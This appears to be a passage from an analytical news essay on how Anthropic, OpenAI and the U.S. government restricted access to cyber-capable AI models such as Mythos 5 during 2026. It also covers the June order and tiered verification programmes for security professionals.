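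Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5 before the Commerce Department acted, so when the model returned to a small group of defenders, the arrangement was close to the one Anthropic had chosen. The government mainly contributed a veto. It went further with Fable 5, temporarily removing a model that Anthropic had judged safe enough for the public.

Laboratories were already restricting release when the government issued its June order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes an administration that, after Mythos, counted on the laboratories' limited-access programmes to get software repaired before adversaries caught up, and then abruptly reversed course. The June order built on the laboratories' practice, and officials then made the practice much harder to refuse.

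Some of the president's allies trace the compulsion itself to a single origin in order to assign blame. David Sacks, who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Anthropic's warnings very probably influenced the government. It is more doubtful that they were necessary, because OpenAI's models were also improving quickly and officials would have had to face the same question within months.

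By autumn the two companies had partly swapped approaches. In June OpenAI released a new general model to a short list of customers, much as Anthropic had done in April. On 6 October Anthropic opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program, in which security professionals apply for one of three tiers, and moved the Glasswing partners into the tier called Specialized Access. The expanded program resembles OpenAI's, which Anthropic had had eight months to study, but the resemblance is only moderate evidence of copying. Anthropic had promised a verification programme on the day it announced Glasswing, and any company that blocks hacking requests on a public model needs some way to exempt professionals.

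It is also unclear how much of the current practice the companies still decide themselves. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). When a company now leaves someone off its list, outsiders often can't tell whether the company or an official decided.
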